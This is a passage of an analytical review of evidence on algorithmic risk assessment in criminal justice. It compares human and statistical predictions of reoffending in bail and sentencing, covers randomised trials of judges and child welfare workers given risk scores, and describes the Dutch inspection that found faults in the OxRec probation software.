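When participants predicted arrests of any kind, the 2018 result held up, and removing the feedback made little difference. When they predicted violent arrests without feedback, they did far worse than COMPAS. They were wrong about 40% of defendants, and only 11% had a violent arrest, so they must have wrongly predicted one for at least 29%, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. People tend to overestimate rare risks even when they know how rare those risks are, but this causes few extra errors when about half the group reoffends. Feedback taught participants to predict arrest less often.

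COMPAS, though, did no better than marking everyone low risk. Most of the gap in the table reflects how high participants rated risk overall, so it is weak evidence about whether they could tell more dangerous people from less dangerous ones.

To test that, Lin and colleagues used two other groups, 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 on probation in a southwestern one, all scored with the LSI-R. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests. Others saw sentences about ten factors that the LSI-R covers, such as drinking and employment. With the short descriptions, participants who got no feedback ranked defendants about as well as the statistical methods did. With the longer ones, they did worse than the statistical methods. The table gives the share of all reoffenders who were in the half of the group rated riskiest. Random ranking would give 50%.

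| Ranked by | Midwestern group | Southwestern group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 66% | 80% |

People's rankings were about as accurate with the longer descriptions as with the shorter ones, so the added detail did not confuse them. The model improved because it could give each additional fact a suitable weight. In the midwestern group, the LSI-R's advantage over people is small, equivalent to finding four or five more of about 90 reoffenders, and the southwestern result is much stronger evidence of an advantage.

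Dressel and Farid disputed the importance of feedback. Farid told Scientific American that judges and probation officers accumulate a lot of information over the years, so a novice with feedback may be closer to a real judge than a novice without it. But judges can learn from experience whether a prediction was right only if they find out what happened. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can never learn that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This one-sided feedback would do little to correct the tendency to overestimate risk.

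Dressel made a stronger point when she said that tools with 65% to 70% accuracy are not good enough for decisions that can put someone in jail for weeks, even if they do slightly better than people.

The experiments made prediction easier than it is in a real court in one way and harder in another. All the facts in the longer descriptions were relevant to risk, so participants did not have to ignore anything misleading. But they never met a defendant or heard a lawyer, so they could not use information that a file omits.

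### Bail decisions in New York

Judges record their decisions but not the predictions behind them, and a decision also depends on what the judge wants to achieve. A judge who jails someone with a low risk of missing court may have misjudged the risk, or may be trying to protect a victim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using bail cases from New York City, where the law limited judges to predictions, chiefly about whether the defendant would return to court.

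Their model used gradient boosted trees. This method fits a small decision tree to past cases, then adds many more, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their results. The researchers used the predictions to simulate two policies. If a court jailed as many people as the judges had but picked them by predicted risk, crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, would fall by up to 24.7%. If the court picked people the same way but kept crime at its existing rate, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people.

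The gains are this large because strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest people. To see why this matters, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 30 have a 50% risk of missing court and 60 have a 10% risk. About 21 of the 90 will miss court. A strict judge with similar cases jails 30 of these 90 people.

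| Whom the strict judge jails | People jailed | Missed court dates among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 high-risk and 20 low-risk people | 30 | 14 |
| 30 high-risk people | 30 | 6 |
| 14 high-risk people | 14 | 14 |

Choosing whom to jail by risk could reduce missed court dates from 14 to 6, or keep them at 14 while jailing 16 fewer people. The lenient judge released everyone in this comparison, so it avoids the problem of selective labels. The headline figures do not avoid it entirely, which is one reason they are maximums.

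Judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. A judge might have good reasons for this that are unrelated to missed court dates. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges were more lenient toward people with jobs or families. They also reported that the simulated policy could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time. These checks make it unlikely that judges' other aims explain the whole result, but they cannot cover every aim a judge might have.

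No court was using this model, and its success is weak evidence about the simpler tools that courts do use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the one trial that compared the PSA with judges, the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions. In a simulation for Virginia's sentencing tool, following the tool's advice every time would have shortened sentences and jailed fewer people, but slightly increased reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it does not solve the problem of selective labels.

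### Testing judges without knowing their aims

A judge who jails more people than the model would may simply care more about missed court dates. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test that allows for this. It checks for decisions that no consistent attitude to risk could explain, even if the judge knew things missing from the records.

If a judge considers a missed court date equally serious for all defendants of the same race and age group, and predicts accurately, the judge will release those below some level of risk and jail those above it. Suppose that, within such a group, 45% of the people released from a high-risk category miss court, while at most 20% of those jailed from a low-risk category would have. The releases make sense only if the judge tolerates a risk of at least 45%, but jailing the low-risk defendants makes sense only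 if the limit is 20% or lower. Private information about individuals cannot remove this contradiction, because it would already have affected whom the judge released and jailed.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 in all. They estimated the limits for jailed defendants by comparing strict and lenient judges. After they corrected for the number of tests, between five and eight of the 25 judges failed, depending on which facts could affect the judge's priorities. The estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from this result. When the outcome also included new arrests, at least 64% failed.

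The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involved people in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk, and most of those mistakes involved Black defendants. Every judge passed in the middle of the range.

"At least" is justified in one sense, since a judge can make many mistakes and still pass the test. But the estimate assumes that the weight judges give to missed court dates can vary only with the defendant's race and age, or with race and whether the charge is a felony. Someone caring alone for a small child might be more likely to miss court, and jailing them might also do more harm. If a judge releases such people out of concern for the child, the test could wrongly classify those decisions as poor prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this problem, and also that New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the figure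 may not describe its judges today.

A statistical rule did at least as well as the judges who failed, under a range of views about how much harm jail does. The results of replacing all the judges were less clear and depended on which of those views one holds. This is a reason to find out which judges a tool would help before assuming that it would help them all.

### Consistent judges and accurate judges

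Judges may already follow simple rules. Research cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that British magistrates' bail decisions often fit a rule with only two factors. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of them, a small decision tree could reproduce at least 85% of decisions.

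That figure exaggerates how predictable the magistrates are. The researchers calculated it after excluding 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases, which no good tree could explain. The magistrates also refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always refused would match most decisions. When the researchers read the records for a sample of the unexplained cases, they found data errors, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

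The comparison between magistrates is more informative. A magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. These differences are strong evidence that the outcome depends on who hears the case, but they do not show who predicts better. Magistrates who agree about a defendant's risk may still disagree about how much risk justifies jail, and the study did not check whether released people came back to court.

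The New York study offers better evidence about whether inconsistency does harm. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting outcomes, and even this model did better than the judges at reducing crime. It kept the judges' general habits but dropped the variation in their decisions between cases that look alike on paper. If that variation had mostly reflected useful private information, dropping it should have made the results worse.

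A language model might be able to use some of that information, since it can read police reports and lawyers' letters as well as count convictions, but none of these comparisons tested one. Machine learning gains most from rich data such as text, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, while the evidence that it beats older methods on the usual short list of facts is mixed. The Broward file would be a poor test for a language model because the defendants' outcomes have been online since 2016, and the model may have seen them in training. A fair test needs cases whose outcomes became known only after training ended. Researchers should also ask the model for probabilities so that they can check its calibration.

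### From better predictions to better decisions

When people and a formula predict the same outcome for the same defendants, researchers can establish which predicts it more accurately. The New York studies come close to making this comparison with real judges, and they give good grounds for thinking that a well-made model can predict more accurately than some of them. But the simulated gains assume that a court always follows the model, which Rambachan and Ludwig call a thought exercise. The gains come entirely from defendants whom the judge and the model would treat differently, so they disappear if judges override the model in those cases.

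## What judges do when they are given scores

Judges may ignore a risk score or rely on it too much. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information suggests it is wrong. Researchers have looked for both problems in laboratory experiments, in court records from places that introduced risk scores, and in a few randomised trials.

### Advice in the laboratory

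In 2019 two teams tested whether an algorithm's advice changes people's predictions of reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. People have a reason to change their predictions only when the advice contradicts them, so 7% of all cases could be a much larger share of the disagreements. If the advice contradicted participants in 28% of cases, for example, they changed their predictions in a quarter of the disagreements.

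In the other experiment, by Green and Chen, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than a control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm itself. The advice reduced false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, though its effects differed by race for high-risk defendants.

Better predictions may not produce better decisions, even in a laboratory. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites further experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. For instance, a participant who sees a prominent risk score may think less about the harm of jail. But unlike judges, participants do not have to jail anyone or face the public if a released defendant commits a crime.

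### Kentucky and Virginia

Most studies of real courts compare decisions before and after a tool was introduced. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies and reported odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of defendants were jailed without a tool, the first ratio would imply about 30% with one. If 40% reoffended without a tool, the second would imply about 36% with one.

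Those would be worthwhile gains, but Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias and called the overall evidence weak. Courts often introduce a tool as part of a wider reform, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of the other changes.

ABA (2026), in the American Bar Association's criminal justice magazine, repeats a 2014 report by a police chiefs' association that crime by people on pretrial release in Kentucky fell 15% while releases rose 70%. If the 15% refers to the number of crimes, the rate per released person halved. If it refers to the rate, the number of crimes rose by about 45%. Either way, the figures do not show what would have happened without the tool.

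Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* had a better comparison, because bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This effect was separate from that of the underlying predictions, which suggests that judges' decisions depend on what a court tells them to do with a score as well as on the score itself.

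Lee and colleagues report that Albright found Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the reform increased racial disparities in release and did not increase releases overall.

Albright's 30% to 40% and the finding of no overall increase can both be right, because her figure covers only bail decisions in marginal cases, and some people who must pay bail do pay it and go home. The racial comparison depends on how well the records capture what judges saw. It could also partly reflect differences between courts, if judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the advice less often.

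Virginia provides more detailed evidence. In the early 2000s, its courts began using one risk tool to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and another to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just below a cutoff score with those just above it. The two groups pose nearly the same risk but get different recommendations, so a gap in their sentences is good evidence that the recommendation affected sentencing.

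Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion.

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentencing for offenders eligible for risk assessment with changes for offenders who were not. This design controls for trends that affected both groups, but not for changes that affected only one. The tool did not reduce incarceration of nonviolent offenders. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the changes cancelled out.

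The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges choose whom to jail. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

The result was disappointing partly because judges were lenient to young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Risk assessment raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 points.

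This leniency is an example of the omitted payoff problem, and Stevenson and Doleac think it may have led earlier studies to overestimate judges' prediction errors. They suspect it also affects bail decisions, where the law is supposed to limit judges to considering risk.

They also tested whether jail had made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. They found that incarceration instead reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A simpler explanation is that future crime is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, their predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

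The researchers found no increase in racial disparities across the state, but could not rule out a moderate increase for sentence length. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores.

The sex offender tool unintentionally lowered sentences for sex offenders overall, even though the sentencing guidelines let a high score justify a longer sentence and gave no reduction for a low one. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who then reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given them political cover to be lenient, although the study could not test this directly.

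The final version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), similarly found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had warned in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study, found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool, which still created extra work for the probation department and may have lengthened pretrial detention.

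### When an override improves a decision

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges are right to depart from a score, using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool recommended releasing 84% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

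Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, to separate skill at prediction from a preference for leniency. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare those defendants with the 80% who have the lowest scores. A judge who spots risks that the tool misses should see less misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the people they release than there would be in the low-score group.

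To deal with selective labels, the researchers used differences between judges, since the court assigned cases effectively at random. For each cutoff score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend far.

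| Defendants released | Share of all defendants | Estimated or observed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |
| Everyone the tool recommended releasing | Just over 80% | 13.8% |
| People the judges actually released | 83% | 15.9% |

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random.

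The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. If the misconduct rate for all defendants is 14.7%, then only about 9% of the people detained would have committed misconduct, so judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. At the top of that range, about 20% of the people detained would have committed misconduct, and the judges' choices would look better than random.

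The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much stronger. It held when the researchers counted only new violent crime, weighted offences by their social cost or changed their estimation method. They also checked whether judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, and found that judges who beat the tool on accuracy tended to do better on fairness too.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and treated the facts it used in much the same way, but they handled the facts it ignored differently. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which had little bearing on risk, and more likely to release people whose files contained warning signs that predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

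Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they reduced their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not drop. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

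It is hard to be sure why the better judges did better, for two reasons. Because the estimates for individual judges were noisy, the researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the tool, so some judges in that group may well be worse than the tool. The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those measures prevented misconduct, some judges may have beaten the tool without being any better at predicting who was dangerous.

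### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the PSA at a defendant's first hearing. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without a deposit. A local formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect. It found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient to women and stricter with men it rated as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. Its counts let readers calculate how the recommendations changed decisions.

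| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the PSA | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own table, 70% is the rate of agreement when judges did not see the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. A court that attributed every matching decision to the tool's influence would greatly overestimate its effect.

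The recommendations changed some decisions in both directions, but judges used cash bail about as often overall. To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers compared the judges' errors with and without the PSA. The records show the false negatives, people released on a signature bond who then missed court or were arrested, but because of selective labels they don't show the false positives, people who got cash bail and did not need it.

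Random assignment gets around this. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble in the group without the PSA and 620 in the group with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. We can then infer that about 20 more of them avoided cash bail because of the PSA, even without knowing how many there are in total. This works only if the PSA affects behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so the estimate could be wrong if defendants learned their scores and acted differently because of them.

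The PSA did not significantly change either type of error for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. This is good evidence that the tool had no large effect on accuracy, but weaker evidence about the quality of its advice. A 6-point rise in agreement means the PSA changed the decision in roughly 53 of 948 cases. If it was right in 60% of them, the overall error rate would fall by only about one percentage point, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The same judge also decided cases with and without the PSA, so any habits learned from it could have carried over to the cases without it.

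### The judge against the score alone

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, but the data still allow a comparison between the PSA's recommendations and judges' decisions. If the judge and the PSA agree, neither can do better than the other. If the PSA recommends cash bail and the judge gives a signature bond, the records show what the person did. The outcome is missing only when the PSA recommends a signature bond and the judge imposes cash bail, which happened in 9% of cases where the judge was not shown the PSA and 7% of cases where the judge was. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases.

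The researchers found that following the PSA alone would lead to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, especially for non-white defendants, without missing significantly fewer people who went on to cause trouble. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable even if a needless cash bail was treated as only about a third as bad as a missed violent offence.

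This appears to contradict the finding that a tool beat 90% of judges, but Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a different tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases without the PSA, while the PSA recommended it in 36%. If 5% of defendants would be arrested for violence, a system that imposes cash bail on 36% must be wrong about at least 31%. A judge who imposes it on 25% can be wrong about at most 30%, even if none of the defendants given cash bail would be arrested for violence. The result for violent crime therefore follows almost entirely from the difference in cash bail rates, and is little evidence of whether the judge or the PSA ranks defendants better.

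A county could make the PSA's recommendations more lenient by changing its local formula, without changing the scores. But the result is a good reason for a county that keeps its current formula not to rely on the tool alone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the best rule for when to show judges the PSA recommendation, using new arrests to measure errors. The best rule was to show it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the warning flag for violence was present. Even this rule would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

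They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open-source language model. They gave it the facts that the PSA uses and told it to act as a Dane County judge. Like the PSA's recommendations, its decisions included much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's. The test used a single prompt, with no examples of local cases and their outcomes, and the model is now old, so the result is poor evidence of what current models could do.

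### Trials outside the courtroom

Child welfare agencies have tested risk scores in more trials than courts have. Their staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate and often miss children at risk. According to *Better Together?* (2025), which describes a field experiment with 4,681 reported families, most first-time confirmed victims had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

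In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed and studied workers' meetings during one such trial in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams discussed 207 reports, and some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams were supposed to form a first view, look at the score and then take it into account.

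If the score matched their view, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but no one discussed those percentages.

When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why the tool was wrong. Sometimes they had good grounds, because the tool used records of past contact with the authorities but not the new report, so it could not take account of a fresh injury. At other times they guessed at how the tool worked, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

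High scores changed only two decisions. In one case, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered how uncertain the evidence was. The study covers one county soon after it began using the tool, and the workers knew researchers were recording them, but the transcripts include reasoning that does not appear in court records.

A larger trial in Northampton County found clearer effects. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors saw the score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

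This is the best evidence here that a score can improve results while leaving the decision to a person. Reports might have fallen partly because some children were living away from home, so the same relatives had less chance to harm them. That would still protect the children, but foster care is a serious intervention, and a count of later reports does not measure its harms.

A tool can also fail because almost nobody uses it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), including Megan Stevenson of the Virginia study, offered public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. They found that the software predicted more accurately than the lawyers did. The lawyers had said they were keen to have it, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

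In interviews, some lawyers distrusted a program that lacked facts they knew, even though it predicted better than they did. Others doubted it was worth changing how they worked. A busy lawyer may have little use for a more accurate forecast unless it changes what they can do for a client, so such objections need not come from a dislike of algorithms.

### Do officials defer to scores or ignore them?

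The strongest test of deference comes from college admissions. Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

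The arbitrary choice of model did not dictate the officers' decisions. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide. People with less information, or with firmer instructions to follow the score, might defer to it more. Because both models were equally accurate, the experiment could not show whether the officers would have responded to a score plainly better than their own judgment.

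Some officials can also tell when a score is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline where some workers had been shown incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were least likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

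In court, the clearest signs of deference appear at the cutoffs. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detention. Virginia judges also treated nonviolent offenders on either side of a cutoff differently, though the two groups posed almost the same risk. Judges in both places gave the recommendations more weight than such a small difference in risk could justify, though they did not follow the tools blindly.

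Albright thinks recommendations influence judges by changing how much blame they risk. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and that person commits a crime, the judge has to answer for it alone, whereas a judge who followed the advice can point to it. If so, officials who set a cutoff change judges' incentives as well as informing them, even where the law leaves the decision to the judge.

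The opposite fear, that scores change nothing, comes partly from looking only at totals. Virginia jailed as many nonviolent offenders as it would have without the tool, but some people went to prison because of their scores and others stayed out. Those imprisoned because of their scores could have grounds to challenge them even if the court's overall statistics had not changed.

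## Inspections of formulas, software and input data

The studies of judges assumed that the software had applied the tool's formula to accurate facts about the person. Nobody had checked this for OxRec, the tool that Dutch probation officers used more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, until government inspectors did so in 2025. They found that the software had never worked correctly.

The developers had published the formula with all its weights. It is a simple formula in which each answer adds to or subtracts from a total, and a further equation turns that total into a probability. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), or "Risky use of algorithms", describes how inspectors compared the published formula with the program code, the design documents and the record of past versions. All the faults they found in the code dated from 2018, when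 the probation service began using the tool.

### Three faults in simple software

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The software swapped them, so it overestimated the risk of people who had not been detained and underestimated the risk of those who had.

The software also counted anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The swapped formulas happened to cancel this mistake, because the software put these people in the wrong group and then used the other group's formula, which was the right one for them. If a programmer had fixed only the swap, the software would have used the wrong formula for these people.

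The remaining fault was in the formula for general reoffending, where the code gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. OxRec is a proportional hazards model, so the correct weight multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77, while the coded weight multiplies it by 1.67. For a drug user whose correct risk is 40%, this fault alone would lower the result to about 38%, so the swap probably distorted the results much more.

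The probation service ran too few software tests to catch any of this. A single test would have been enough: if someone had calculated an invented person's risk by hand from the published formula and entered the same answers into the software, the results would have differed. The Dutch validation study could not have revealed the faults, because the developers tested the formula before the service started using its own software, which produced the scores the courts received.

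### How many scores were wrong

To estimate the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated each combination's risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's system did.

| Effect on the simulated combinations | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low | 75%, by 4.9 points on average | 58%, by 1.0 point |
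| Risk too high | 25%, by 6.2 points on average | 42%, by 0.8 points |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The errors for violence were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, about 21% of combinations ended up in the wrong category, usually one that was too low.

The simulation gave every combination equal weight, however rare it is among real suspects, so multiplying 21% by 43,500 does not show that some 9,000 people a year got the wrong category. It also counted two design choices as faults, the Dutch version's omission of severe mental illness and of migration background, both of which are in the original formula. If the simulation also included every combination of those two factors, half of its imaginary people had a severe mental illness. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, puts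 the real share in comparable groups at no more than 3%.

Fazel said in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the original developers had no part in the local software and that the inspectorate had overstated the effect. In the developers' own simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%.

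Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the average error can be small even when individual errors are large. In the inspectorate's simulation, the scores for general reoffending were too low by about 2 points on average, but the typical error was about 5 points. If Fazel's 1% is the same kind of average, many people could still have seriously wrong scores. Neither simulation can establish how many real people had them. The probation service has collected data with the tool since 2018, and running the correct formula on those records would give a much better answer.

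Even that would not reveal how many decisions changed. The inspectorate did not study how the scores affected probation officers' advice, or what prosecutors and courts did with that advice. Officers' final judgments matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but the Dane County trial showed that agreement can be high even when nobody has seen the recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that the scores had some influence. The software showed officers the result immediately before asking for their own conclusion, and it automatically copied the percentage and category into the report. A training podcast told staff that their judgment without the tool was about as reliable as a coin toss. It also suggested that an officer who thought a person's risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the boundary. An error of five points would make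 that check useless. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec's result, in every case the one for general reoffending, which had the larger errors.

### Swedish weights for Dutch suspects

Even if the software had been correct, OxRec's weights would still have come from a different population. The developers had fitted the formula to data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied it to prisoners, convicted people who were never detained, and suspects who had not yet been convicted.

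Before the launch, the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers scaled everyone's result down by the same factor. This corrects the average but leaves the relative importance of age, drugs and employment as it was in Sweden. The AUC was 0.75 in the Swedish study and 0.68 in the Dutch one.

Fazel objects that OxRec doesn't rely on old Swedish data because the developers revised it for the Netherlands. He is right about the overall level of risk, but the weights still rely on the Swedish data, which supports the inspectorate's criticism.

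The meaning of the questions had changed too. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. A parent at home therefore gets the reduction in risk that the Swedish data linked to paid work, though nobody knows whether unpaid childcare has the same effect. Definitions differ for 11 of the 13 inputs, and the validation researchers thought this might have contributed to the lower accuracy.

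The Dutch validation data had no information about severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the tool scores everyone as if they had none. This makes the estimated risk too low for people who do have such an illness, and an officer cannot enter it. Migration background was left out deliberately, because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity. Instead, everyone scored in the Netherlands gets 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants.

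The inspectorate objects that averages like this suit calculations about whole populations but produce errors for individuals. I think this objection is weaker than it sounds for migration background, because adding a constant to everyone's total can't change how the tool ranks them, and the "error" is a departure from a formula that the service had good reason not to use. The better criticism is that the service never re-estimated the other weights. Weights in such a model depend on one another, so removing one input should change them all.

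Leaving out ethnicity also does not stop other inputs from acting as proxies for it. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could do this, and the inspectorate adds that income is another likely proxy. The probation service replied to van Dijck that the neighbourhood score usually changes the result by no more than two percentage points. An effect this small would limit the possible harm, but it also weakens the case for keeping the score, because under Dutch human rights guidance such a proxy is acceptable only if it substantially improves the tool. Nobody had tested how well OxRec works without the neighbourhood score.

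The inspectors also examined three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences and found no coding errors. But they found that "high" risk begins at 19.6% on one of these tools, the STATIC-99R, while on OxRec it begins at 30% for violence and 50% for any offence. Officers who use the STATIC-99R see the label without the percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both tools.

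### What happened after the inspection

The inspectorate warned the probation service's directors in July 2025. They paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings went to parliament, according to the justice ministry's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The ministry attributes the delay to the preparation needed to pause the tool responsibly. Officers still assess risk, but a colleague's review has replaced the score as a check on their judgment.

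The service had already repaired the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025. The ministry mentions a few other changes but does not specify whether they included the rule about detentions under six months, which the swap had cancelled out. The service plans to check the software fully before using OxRec again. It has also ordered a privacy assessment and will investigate whether using neighbourhood and income as inputs is discriminatory.

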